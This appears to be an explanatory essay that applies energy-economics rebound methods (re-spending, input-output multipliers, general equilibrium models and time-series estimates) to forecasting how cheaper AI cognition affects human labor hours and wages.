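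A researcher who solved these problems still could not forecast labor demand from hours alone. Suppose machine cognition makes up 10% of an industry's costs, and a 10% fall in its price reduces human hours by 0.5%. The formula s_M(ε − σ) then implies only that ε is 0.5 lower than σ. Customers might hardly respond to price (ε = 0.3, σ = 0.8) or respond strongly (ε = 1.5, σ = 2). If AI later reached the limit of what it could take over, so that σ fell to zero, the next 10% price cut would raise hours by 0.3% in the first case and 1.5% in the second.

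## How the saved money is spent, and how many workers it employs

Studies of occupations count the people who do one kind of work, so they miss what customers do with the money they save. If AI halves the price of a tax return and nobody files a second one, customers have money left over, and whatever they buy with it also takes labor. Energy economists call the equivalent effect indirect rebound. Nobody records what a household did with the $20 it saved on electricity, so economists calculate the effect from how much the household saved, what it probably bought, and how much energy it took to produce those purchases.

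### The energy in a dollar of spending

The third number comes from an input-output table, which shows what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its own output. Suppose a restaurant uses 3,000 British thermal units (BTU) of energy per dollar of sales and buys 40 cents' worth of food. Food producers use 5,000 BTU per dollar and buy 30 cents' worth of supplies from one another. Those suppliers buy supplies too, so a dollar spent in the restaurant takes

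3,000 + 0.4 × 5,000 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …) = 3,000 + 2,000/0.7 ≈ 5,900 BTU

The economist Wassily Leontief worked out how to do this sum for all industries at once. If A is the table of purchases per dollar and v lists each industry's own energy use per dollar, the energy in a dollar of each product, including all its suppliers, is

z = v(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse does the same job as dividing by 0.7.

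Thomas and Azevedo (2013), in *Estimating direct and indirect rebound effects for U.S. households with input–output analysis*, combined a table of the 2002 US economy with a 2004 survey of household spending. If a household spends its savings in the same proportions as the rest of its budget, then

indirect rebound = (1 − direct rebound) × (energy per dollar of other purchases / energy per dollar of the fuel saved)

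The first factor is needed because money spent on extra driving can't be spent on anything else. Assuming a direct rebound of 10%, Thomas and Azevedo found an indirect rebound of 5–15% for both energy and greenhouse gases, depending on the fuel and the household's income.

Households spend an extra dollar somewhat differently from the rest of their budget. In *Energy Efficiency and Rebound Effects in the United States* (Thomas, 2012), food took 8% of the average household's budget but only 1–3% of the next dollar, while gasoline took 4% of the budget and 5–9% of the next dollar. The ranges come from different demand models, and the choice of model changed the indirect rebound by only one to three percentage points. Thomas leaves out the extra cost of efficient appliances and any money that households save. Including either would lower the rebound. *Living up to expectations* (2015), a British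 study, instead used a model of household demand to estimate how spending on each good responds to the prices of the others.

The result also depends on what the researcher counts. When households save natural gas, the indirect rebound can reach 30–40% for sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides. Burning gas emits little sulfur dioxide, so saving a dollar's worth prevents little pollution, but the household may spend that dollar on electricity from a coal plant. Similarly, a shift in spending can affect total labor and cognitive labor differently.

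### Borenstein's car and light bulb

In *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound And Some Implications*, Borenstein (2013) splits a household's response into income and substitution effects, as Heun and colleagues do. Borenstein counts as extra income only the money left after paying for the better machine, and objects that when a car becomes more efficient, most researchers count the energy in the extra driving but not the energy in the purchases the driver gave up to pay for that driving.

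In 2011 the United States used about 6,500 BTU per dollar of economic output. Borenstein found no evidence that people spend extra money on things that take more or less energy per dollar than this average, and so used the average. If a better machine costs nothing extra and people use it no more than the old one, the rebound is 6,500 divided by the number of BTU in a dollar's worth of fuel.

| Fuel saved | BTU per dollar of fuel | Rebound from re-spending |
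|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 47,500 | 13.6% |
| Electricity | 117,200 | 5.5% |
| Natural gas | 230,000 | 2.8% |

For a car, Borenstein added the cost of the upgrade and the extra driving. A sedan that gets 50 miles per gallon instead of 25 costs $3,000 more, and its owner drives 12,000 miles a year for 15 years.

1. With no extra driving, the owner would save 3,600 gallons, or 513 million BTU.
2. The fuel saved is worth $8,723 at the time of purchase. The owner spends $3,000 of this on the upgrade and the rest on other things, which together take 56 million BTU to produce.
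3. With an elasticity of 0.2, halving the fuel cost of a mile leads to 15% more driving, or 26,640 miles. Each extra mile takes 4,080 BTU, but it also costs 25 cents that would have bought other things containing about 1,620 BTU. The net increase is about 2,460 BTU a mile, or 66 million BTU in all.

The rebound is (56 + 66)/513, or about 24%. Backfire would require the owner to drive more than twice as far as before. For LED bulbs that replace incandescent ones, re-spending cancels only 6% of the saving. Even with an elasticity of 0.8, which is higher than Fouquet and Pearson's recent figure for lighting, the total rebound is 43%. Borenstein concludes that backfire is unlikely in both cases, though the calculations leave out economy-wide effects.

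As Gillingham and colleagues describe, when a household moves a dollar from one purchase to another, total energy use falls if the new purchase takes less energy per dollar and rises if it takes more. Backfire from re-spending is rare because fuel takes far more energy per dollar than almost anything else people buy.

### Jobs per dollar

The same method works for labor if jobs or hours per dollar replace energy per dollar. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes tables of the jobs that $1 million of each industry's output supports, both in the industry and at its suppliers. The agency withdrew its current tables in February 2026 because of an error in the underlying data, according to its *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* page. The figures below come from an older compilation, the Economic Policy Institute's *Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand, all private-sector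 industries*. Prices have risen since then, so the differences between industries are more useful than the job counts themselves.

Suppose customers spend $1 million less on legal services or on software publishers and spend it somewhere else.

| Industry | Jobs in the industry | Jobs at suppliers | Total | Change if the money came from legal services | Change if it came from software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
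| Legal services | 4.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | – | – |
| Software publishers | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.8 | – | – |
| Restaurants and bars | 13.2 | 6.5 | 19.7 | +12.0 | +13.9 |
| Home health care | 13.3 | 5.5 | 18.9 | +11.2 | +13.1 |
| Hospitals | 4.9 | 6.0 | 10.9 | +3.2 | +5.1 |
| Data processing and hosting | 1.9 | 6.5 | 8.4 | +0.7 | +2.6 |

Every shift in spending away from legal advice and software adds jobs, even a shift to more computing, because legal advice and software support fewer jobs per dollar than what people buy instead. In energy terms, this is backfire. But a large number of jobs per dollar is partly a sign of low pay. A restaurant takes in about $76,000 per worker, which has to cover food and rent as well as wages, while a law office takes in about $246,000.

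The table also counts each part-time job as one full job. If restaurant jobs averaged 25 hours a week and legal jobs 36, the 13.2 restaurant jobs would provide as many hours of work as 9.1 legal jobs.

Most of the new jobs may not be cognitive. If four-fifths of the 7.7 jobs that legal spending supports are cognitive, or about 6.2 jobs, then 31% of the jobs that restaurant spending supports would have to be cognitive to replace them. Two-thirds of those jobs are in the restaurants themselves, so if few of these are cognitive, nearly every job at the suppliers would have to be. For hospitals the required share is 57%, which is plausible because they employ many doctors, nurses and administrators. Moving $1 million from legal services to restaurants could therefore raise total employment by 12 jobs and still reduce the demand for human cognitive labor.

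*The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds a similar split in US data. As households grow richer, they spend more on industries that employ many high-skilled and many low-skilled workers. The paper attributes about a quarter of the rise in high-skilled workers' share of hours between 1980 and 2016 to this shift in spending, and about half of the rise in low-skilled workers' share. Re-spending thus favors high-skilled and low-skilled workers over people with mid-level office skills.

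All of this applies only if customers have money left over, which requires an ε below 1. If ε is above 1, they spend more on the cheaper service and have less to spend on other things. Suppose clients spend $1 million a year on legal work and its price falls by 10%. With an ε of 0.5, they save about $51,000, enough to support one job in restaurants and at their suppliers. With an ε of 1.5, they spend about $54,000 more on legal work, and if they eat out less to pay for it, about one such job disappears. A study that counts only jobs in the industry whose price fell will therefore overstate the gain for workers as a whole when demand is elastic, and overstate the loss when it is inelastic.

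### Who gets the savings

A household that uses less gasoline keeps the money it saves. When a law firm saves labor, the money can go to its clients, its owners, its remaining lawyers or the company that sells the AI. The industry formula assumes that prices fall with costs, so clients get the savings. Many clients are businesses, which may keep the savings or pass them on to their own customers. Household spending surveys can't be used to trace that money.

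A lawyer who loses a job also cuts back on spending, an effect with no real equivalent in energy. The Economic Policy Institute's table has a column for the jobs that workers support by spending their pay, along with the public-sector jobs that tax revenue funds. In legal services, every ten jobs in the industry and at its suppliers support about six of these other jobs.

Suppose that law firms cut their payroll by $1 million and that each job costs $150,000 in pay and benefits. About 6.7 people lose their jobs, and the loss of their spending and taxes eliminates 3.9 more jobs, for a total of 10.6. The firms spend a fifth of the savings, or $200,000, on AI, leaving $800,000. If AI suppliers support as many jobs per dollar as data processing companies do, the $200,000 supports 2.6 jobs. The table shows the effect on jobs if the people who receive the $800,000 spend all or part of it on hospital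 care. It includes the jobs that the new workers' spending and taxes support.

| Share of the $800,000 that they spend | Jobs gained, including AI suppliers | Net change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.7 | +5.1 |
| 60% | 10.4 | −0.2 |
| 30% | 6.5 | −4.1 |

The same technology could add or remove jobs depending on who benefits, because clients might spend most of the money they gain from lower legal bills, while wealthy partners might put most of a higher profit into savings. Those savings may still employ someone, for example if a bank lends them to a builder, but that can take time. The figure of 2.6 jobs for AI suppliers may also be too high, because these companies spend heavily on chips and the older data processing firms in the table probably did not.

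Borenstein's analysis of gas bills also corrects for savings that are someone else's loss. If a household stops using gas that it paid $10 for and that cost the utility $6 to supply, it saves $10, but only $6 of that is new income overall. The other $4 helped pay for the utility's pipes, and now other customers or shareholders have to cover it. Similarly, when an AI company cuts its price by accepting a smaller profit, its customers gain what its shareholders lose. Only a fall in the cost of producing tokens gives the two groups together more to spend.

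### Services that people want from people

Calculations based on an input-output table use a fixed number of workers per dollar for each industry, such as restaurants or hospitals, from when the table was drawn up. If AI and robots cut those numbers too, re-spending will support fewer jobs. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that much of the money will go to services where this can't happen, because customers are paying for the human involvement itself. Imas calls these services the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, child care, hospitality, crafts and the arts.

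The argument has three steps. Automation makes ordinary goods cheap, which leaves people with more money. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their money on things that lose part of their value when a machine supplies them. Employers then hire people to provide these things.

Imas supports the second step with research on how spending changes as countries grow. The main source is a paper by Diego Comin and colleagues, described in Dartmouth's *New Study Finds That Income, Not Prices, Drives the Economy* (2021). It found that richer consumers spend more on services such as health and education and less on food and manufactured goods. According to Imas, rising incomes account for over 75% of these shifts in spending between sectors, and changes in relative prices account for the rest. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found that higher-income American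 households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people value human work for its own sake. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a human artist, but only 21% to one made by AI. Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

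The evidence is stronger for the shift toward services than for a preference for work done by people. Nearly all the spending data come from a time when only a person could teach a class or care for a patient, so they can't show whether rich households were paying for a human teacher or just for teaching. The experiment tests the preference directly, but it uses art, whose buyers already care who made it, and few clients may care in the same way who prepares their tax return.

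Even where the preference is real, the number of jobs depends on the service. In the Economic Policy Institute's table, $1 million spent on child day care supports 21 jobs in the industry itself, while the same amount on performing arts companies supports fewer than four. Day care takes in only about $47,000 per worker, so a programmer who moved there would probably take a large pay cut.

Workers also need customers who can pay. A reader of the essay objected that it assumes productivity gains will reach the population, which may not happen in the United States. Imas has warned elsewhere that if labor's share of income collapses, total demand will fall because displaced workers cannot buy anything and the owners of capital already have enough. Imas answers that people never get enough status and exclusivity, so the rich would go on spending. That might keep people employed, but a few wealthy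 buyers would then decide what work many of them did.

Philip Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* makes the most detailed case against relying on this preference. Trammell expects workers' share of all income to fall toward zero once machines can do everything people can, for three main reasons.

- **Other things can stay valuable too.** Land, minerals and natural beaches are also in limited supply. Weapons and marketing can stay valuable even as their supply grows, because what matters is having more than one's rivals. Spending could go to these instead of to people.
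- **Human services take up the customer's time.** An evening at a concert is an evening without whatever entertainment machines can offer by then. Trammell thinks rich passengers who prefer a driverless taxi would not ride with a human driver even for free.
- **Machines will supply new products.** Americans drink several times as much soda as they did a century ago, but the original Coca-Cola's share of sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, because companies kept inventing alternatives.

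The third reason also weakens the comparison between rich and poor households. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell wrote that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on handmade goods since the Dark Ages, and that people are now hundreds of times richer, yet human performers still receive almost none of total spending. Rich households today can only choose among today's products, so their spending can't show what people would buy after decades of new ones. Trammell notes a similar result in Hubmer's own model for recent decades, where richer households favored labor-intensive goods but labor's share of income fell anyway because technology kept creating new uses for capital.

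Imas replies in the essay that performers and artists are too narrow a category. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas accepts that labor's share of income may fall, and claims only that it will remain substantial. The two disagree most about how much of a nurse's or teacher's work is valuable because a person does it. If machines take over the rest of the job, a hospital may need fewer nurses per patient, even if every patient insists on a human nurse.

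## Whole-economy models and time series

Re-spending calculations hold prices, wages and the number of workers per dollar fixed. If AI displaced thousands of lawyers at once, all of these would change. The lawyers would accept lower pay, so other employers would hire some of them, and companies building data centers would compete with everyone else for electricians and loans. To include such responses, energy economists mainly either simulate a whole economy or search decades of records for unexplained drops in energy use and track what happened next.

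### Simulating every market at once

Most estimates of economy-wide rebound come from computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, which solve for the prices that balance supply and demand in all markets together. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 21 such studies. A typical study goes through these steps:

1. The researchers start from a social accounting matrix, a table of what industries, households, governments and foreign buyers paid one another in one year.
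2. They choose equations for how producers and consumers respond to prices, take the elasticities from earlier research or assume them, and set the remaining numbers so that the model reproduces that year.
3. They raise the productivity of energy, often by 5%, in some or all industries.
4. A computer finds the new prices, wages and quantities.
5. They compare energy use with a run of the model that has no improvement, and calculate R from the difference.

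Unlike an elasticity estimated from gasoline prices, a whole-economy model includes effects across the economy, from exports to wages, but its results depend on equations that the researchers wrote. The elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs matters most, and Brockway and colleagues find only a "tenuous link" between estimates of it and the values that modelers use. A study of Spain estimated rebound at 87%, but other plausible settings gave results from 15% to 230%. For Italy, the main estimate was 21% and the range was 5% to 210%.

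Rebound estimates can differ just as much between places. The same 5% gain gave a rebound of around 30% in a model of the UK and more than 130% in a model of Scotland, mainly because Scotland exports a lot of electricity to the rest of Britain. Models of a city and of the whole country could give different rebounds for AI for the same reason, since a city can sell cheaper legal work to its neighbors.

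Stern describes CGE models as consistent with theory but usually not well validated. Because modelers choose the parameters to reproduce the base year, matching that year doesn't test the model. A test would be to forecast energy use after an actual efficiency improvement and compare the forecast with what happened.

### Why rebound can be negative

It is hard to tell which of a large model's equations produced its answer. Lemoine (2018), in *General Equilibrium Rebound from Energy Efficiency Innovation*, built a model simple enough to solve with algebra. Many industries make consumer goods from labor and energy, and one more industry supplies the energy. When one of the consumer industries becomes more energy-efficient, total energy use changes by

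supply amplifier × supply dampener × (direct effect + output price effect + labor supply effect + wage effect)

The direct effect is the change in the industry's energy use if prices don't change. The output price effect comes from the industry's product getting cheaper, and the next two effects come from changes in hours and pay. The amplifier is greater than 1 because the energy industry itself uses energy, so any change in its sales also changes its own energy use. The dampener, usually a little below 1, reflects the labor that the energy industry draws from other industries.

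The output price effect raises energy use if customers substitute between goods more readily than the industry substitutes between inputs. This is again the condition that ε exceeds σ, but ε now measures substitution among consumer goods.

In Lemoine's published version, which uses American cost shares, letting all markets adjust lowers the average rebound in consumer industries from 39% to 28%. The same adjustment raises rebound from 42% to 80% for an improvement in the energy industry, because every other industry gets cheaper energy. These figures assume an ε of 0.9, a fixed labor supply and low values of σ, about a third on average. Stern notes that higher values of σ would mean more rebound.

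The amplifier also explains how energy use can fall by more than the efficiency gain. Suppose a factory needs 10 fewer units of electricity and the power company used 2 units of energy to supply them. If nobody responds in any other way, the economy saves 12 units against a potential saving of 10, so R is −20%. Economists call this super-conservation. It requires a low σ in the industry that improved and an energy industry that uses a lot of energy itself.

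Labor also has a supply chain. Law firms, for example, employ recruiters, trainers and managers to keep lawyers at work. If AI saves 100 hours of lawyers' time and the firm then needs 15 fewer hours of recruiting and supervision, the rebound in human hours is −15% before clients order any more legal work. A study that counts only lawyers would miss those 15 hours.

Rebound can also shrink over time. When energy demand falls, suppliers earn less and invest less, so energy eventually becomes more expensive again. The same could happen with labor if employers stop training beginners and experienced workers become scarce.

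### When the improvement costs money

Nearly all these models treat greater efficiency as free. Fullerton and Ta (2019), in *Costs of energy efficiency mandates can reverse the sign of rebound*, compare a free discovery with a government rule that forces people to buy more efficient appliances than they would choose. Both make an extra mile of driving or hour of cooling cheaper. But the rule also leaves households poorer, so they buy less of everything, including goods that take energy to make. In the cases Fullerton and Ta consider most plausible, total rebound from a stricter rule is negative.

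In their model, a free discovery raises energy use if an efficiency rule is already in force. Manufacturers use the discovery to meet the same standard more cheaply, so efficiency does not improve. Households then have more money to spend, which increases energy use.

Staffing rules could do the same for labor. If the law requires a hospital to have one nurse for every five patients, AI that handles the nurses' paperwork cannot reduce the number of nurses per patient. But if AI also makes the rest of the hospital cheaper to run, the hospital may treat more patients and hire more nurses. Without the rule, the same AI might lead it to employ fewer nurses. The opposite case is a company that orders its staff to use AI tools before the tools pay for themselves. Its costs rise and its sales fall, and both reduce the hours of labor it needs.

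### Finding efficiency gains in the historical record

Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019), in *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions*, tried to avoid assuming any elasticities. They used monthly US data on total energy use, the price of energy and gross domestic product (GDP). A vector autoregression predicts each month's value of every series from the recent values of all three. The prediction errors reflect whatever was new that month, such as a jump in the oil price, a recession, or technology that uses less energy.

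One event can move all three series at once, so the errors must next be separated into independent causes, which economists call structural shocks. Economists often do this by imposing a theory, for example that a certain shock has no permanent effect on a certain variable. That would not work here, because assuming that an efficiency gain has no permanent effect on energy use would mean assuming that rebound is 100%, and rebound is what they are trying to measure.

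Bruns and colleagues instead used independent component analysis, a machine-learning method that can separate two voices recorded by two microphones. It finds causes that are as statistically independent of each other as possible, and it works only if at most one of them is normally distributed. Of the three shocks, the team labeled the one with the largest immediate effect on energy use as the change in efficiency.

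In the monthly data, a typical efficiency shock immediately cuts energy use by about 1.7%. Bruns and colleagues treat this initial drop as the potential saving and the reduction that remains later as the actual saving. After a year, the reduction is less than 0.4%, so rebound is 78%.

| Time since the shock | Monthly data, 1992–2016 | Quarterly data, 1973–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 78% | 61% |
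| 2 years | 94% | 90% |
| 4 years | 101% | 116% |
| 6 years | 101% | 123% |

Three other ways of separating the shocks gave similar rebounds after four years, 99–101% in the monthly data and 108–117% in the quarterly data. The quarterly figures are much less certain. The 90% confidence interval for the 116% estimate runs from 81% to 138%, so it includes both backfire and a lasting saving. Adding industrial production and the mix of fuels to the model made little difference.

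The method cannot detect a response that happens at the same time as the improvement. For example, a carmaker may put a more efficient engine into a heavier car, so part of the gain never appears in the fuel statistics. Bruns and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the gain is lost this way, the method would estimate a true rebound of 50% as 33%, and a true rebound of 125% as 133%. The error is smallest for rebounds near 100%, where their estimates fall.

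A more serious problem is that the shock labeled "efficiency" is any drop in energy use that prices and output do not explain. A mild winter causes such a drop, which reverses when the weather does. If many of the shocks were like this, the method would find a rebound near 100% even if nobody had become more efficient. Stern, one of the three authors, acknowledges in the survey that it is easy to question whether the paper identified an efficiency improvement.

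Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021), in *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, reduced the risk that something else explains the shocks by condensing 41 to 56 other series for each country, including exchange rates, unemployment and producer prices, into two background factors and adding these to the model. They estimated rebound after two years at 78% to 101% in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US. The European data covered only 141 months. The method also requires that at most one of the shocks be normally distributed, which statistical tests could not confirm.

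A single set of estimates for 40 years also assumes that the economy responds the same way throughout. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, let the responses change from month to month between 1976 and 2024. At six business-cycle peaks, rebound was between 76% and 87% after one year and between 97% and 100% after three. It was highest in 1990, when energy use slightly exceeded its original level, and the estimates for 2020 were almost the same as those for 1980. These whole-economy estimates do not show the decline that Small and Van Dender found for driving.

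Santetti's estimates of close to 100% are weaker evidence than they seem. Santetti used a statistical filter to remove the long-run trend from energy use and prices before estimating the model. Economists usually set this filter to compare each month with a prediction based on data from two years earlier. With that setting, even a permanent fall in energy use would vanish from the filtered series after about two years, and the calculation would count this as rebound. The problem affects the first-year figures less.

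### Half, or all of it?

In 2013 Gillingham and three co-authors wrote in *Nature* that economy-wide rebound was at most 60%. According to Stern, they relied on two papers by Terry Barker and colleagues. The later paper simulated the energy-saving policies that the International Energy Agency recommended in 2006, using a model of 20 world regions and 41 industries whose relationships were estimated from data. In the simulation, rebound was about 50% by 2030, mostly because output grew. Barker and colleagues assumed the size of the direct rebound and used the model to estimate the rest.

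Brockway and colleagues found an average rebound of 58% in the 21 CGE studies and 71% in 12 studies that used other methods. They conclude that rebound may cancel more than half of the potential energy saving. They count ten of the 12 as finding about 50% or more, though their table lists three with main estimates of 40% or less. The studies define efficiency so differently that an average of them is at best a rough guide. One of the 12 reported rebounds for individual countries ranging from −2,716% in Brazil to 636% in Indonesia.

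The other prominent estimate of around 100% comes from Rausch and Schwerin's *Does Higher Energy Efficiency Lower Economy-Wide Energy Use?* They fitted a growth model to American data for 1960–2011, then ran it again with the prices of energy and energy-using equipment held constant, so that nobody had a reason to become more efficient. They estimated rebound at 102%. In their model, a machine's energy needs are fixed once it is built. Cheaper equipment leads firms to install more of it, and each additional machine adds to energy use. Stern considers this probably the most credible calibrated model, but points out that a fall in the price of equipment raises energy use in the model whatever the other numbers are.

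The same assumption would determine the result for AI. If every copy of a program needed one human operator, cheaper programs would always create jobs, but the model would have no such mechanism for creating jobs if programs ran without operators.

For energy, a rebound above 50% looks likely once every market has adjusted, but the evidence for 100% depends on two methods that each tend to produce that result. Direct rebound in households is usually below 30%, so a forecast that counts only the customer's response can miss more than half of the total rebound.

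### Hours, wages or both

In Lemoine's model, suppliers can produce any amount of energy at a price that depends only on the wage. The supply of working hours can't expand as easily, because the number of adults changes slowly, each can work only so many hours, and training a lawyer takes years. Higher demand for energy therefore mostly increases the amount produced, while higher demand for labor largely raises pay. Saunders's growth model also treated the two inputs differently, fixing the price of energy but the quantity of labor.

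Suppose that AI raises what a worker produces in an hour by *g* percent, that R is the rebound at a fixed wage, and that people offer φ% more hours when pay rises by 1%. For small changes,

change in wage = (R − 1)g / (R + φ)

change in hours = φ × change in wage

The value of φ depends on the group and the period. Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot study gives a rough estimate. In that study, wages fell by 0.42% and the share of people in work fell by 0.2 percentage points. If about 60% of people have jobs, employment fell by about a third of a percent, or about 0.8% for every 1% fall in pay. The table applies this estimate to a 10% gain in an economy where labor makes up 60% of costs, using Saunders's short-run formula for R.

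| How hours respond to pay | σ = 0.7 (R = 1.75) | σ = 0.3 (R = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Wage fixed, any number of hours available | Hours +7.5%, pay unchanged | Hours −2.5%, pay unchanged |
| φ = 0.8 | Hours +2.4%, pay +2.9% | Hours −1.3%, pay −1.6% |
| Hours fixed | Hours unchanged, pay +4.3% | Hours unchanged, pay −3.3% |

In the bottom row, the rebound in hours is exactly 100% in both columns, but workers are better off in one and worse off in the other. A forecast of hours alone would miss this difference, so a forecast has to give both numbers, or at least state which one it holds fixed.

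Employers also rarely cut the pay of current employees, so a fall in demand may first reduce the number of jobs, while a rise may first increase pay. The payroll data fit this pattern, since the number of young workers in exposed occupations fell while their base pay hardly changed. Workers can move into or out of one occupation much more easily than into or out of the whole workforce, so φ is larger for paralegals than for all workers together.

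CGE modelers make this choice when they decide which quantities to hold fixed, which they call the model's closure. Some hold total employment constant and others let it vary. The choice also affects the estimated energy rebound. In a British model that Brockway and colleagues describe, the rebound in electricity is 21% if hours worked hardly respond to pay and 47% if they respond easily, because a shortage of workers limits how much firms can expand.

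A model that holds employment constant cannot show AI reducing total employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year employment projections also assume full employment in the final year, so they can show jobs shifting from accountants to nurses but not a general fall in demand for workers. Brockway and colleagues make the same criticism of the models behind global climate scenarios, which start with assumed paths for output and energy demand and then set efficiency to match.

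A CGE model built for AI would need at least two further changes. It would have to let machines take over tasks, not just raise labor productivity, and it would have to separate cognitive workers from other workers and limit how quickly people move between the two groups. Each change adds elasticities that nobody has measured.

### A time series for labor

Macroeconomists have already done something close to the Bruns study with labor in place of energy. In 1999 Jordi Galí separated the effects of technology shocks on American productivity and hours from those of other shocks, by assuming that only technology can permanently change output per hour. Hours fell after a positive technology shock, so short-run rebound (R) was below 100%.

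Others have disputed nearly every part of this. Bruns and colleagues cite research showing that changes in capital taxes can also permanently affect productivity, and that true productivity fluctuates only about half as much as the usual measure, because firms use their machines more intensively in good times. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson (2003), in *What Happens After a Technology Shock?*, found that hours rise. They traced the disagreement mainly to how researchers treat slow movements in hours per person, which Galí's method removes by looking only at changes. As with Santetti's filter, how researchers handle the trend can determine the sign of the result.

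A version for AI would need much the same kinds of records as a study of one service, but covering the whole economy over many years.

| Needed | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Price of cognitive services | Token prices, indexes of legal and accounting fees | The price of a finished task of constant quality, including work that clients now do themselves with AI |
| Hours | Monthly hours by industry | Hours by occupation and task, including freelancers |
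| Wages | Hourly and base pay | Bonuses and shares, which matter in software |
| Output | GDP, firms' revenue | The number of contracts, tax returns or programs |
| Time | Four years since ChatGPT | Decades of further observations |

The Bruns study used 298 monthly observations, and Berner and colleagues used 141 for each European country. If the series starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers will have 141 months of data in 2034 and 298 in 2047. They could start the series earlier and include older software, but then most of the data would come from before machines could write a contract. Letting the responses drift over time, as Santetti does, helps only if the economy changes gradually enough for researchers to estimate the changes from the data.

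Labeling the shock would also be harder than it is for energy. An unexplained fall in hours could come from AI, retirements, lower immigration or a pandemic. Researchers could count a shock as AI only if it lowers the price of cognitive services and raises output. Bruns and colleagues considered rules of this kind for energy and rejected them, because infinitely many accounts of past shocks can satisfy the same rule, with no clear way to choose among them.

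### Macroeconomic models of AI

With so little data, economists forecast the effects of AI mainly with models. The best-known cautious forecast is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It uses Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain across the economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on each. Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and about 23% of those as worth automating within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14.4% on those tasks, the gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over ten years. Allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn lowers the estimate to less than 0.53%.

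The inputs are now old. The savings estimates came from early experiments with AI in writing and customer support, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision. If AI were worth using for all the exposed tasks, the same calculation would give about 2.9%.

A small productivity gain does not protect workers, because it leaves less extra output to create jobs. Suppose people did all the tasks in an economy, AI then took over 4.6% of them, and customers kept spending the same fraction of their money on each task. Output would grow by 0.66% and total pay would fall by about 4%. Acemoglu does not forecast this, because AI helps people instead of replacing them in many of those tasks, and his model assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. He does predict that AI will widen the gap between income from capital and income from work.

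More recent models let hours or wages fall much further. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden gain cuts paid hours at once. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automation lowers wages by crowding people into the remaining tasks, while investment in more machines raises wages by making those tasks more valuable. Wages can rise for a long time and then collapse once machines can do every task, or rise forever if there are always harder tasks that only people can do.

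*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the model, as computing power grows, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labor's share of total income approaches zero, though some people may still have jobs. If better software halved the computing power needed to review a contract, and the value of computing power stayed the same, the wage for reviewing contracts would also halve. Lawyers could still work the same hours, in which case a study of rebound in hours would report 100%.
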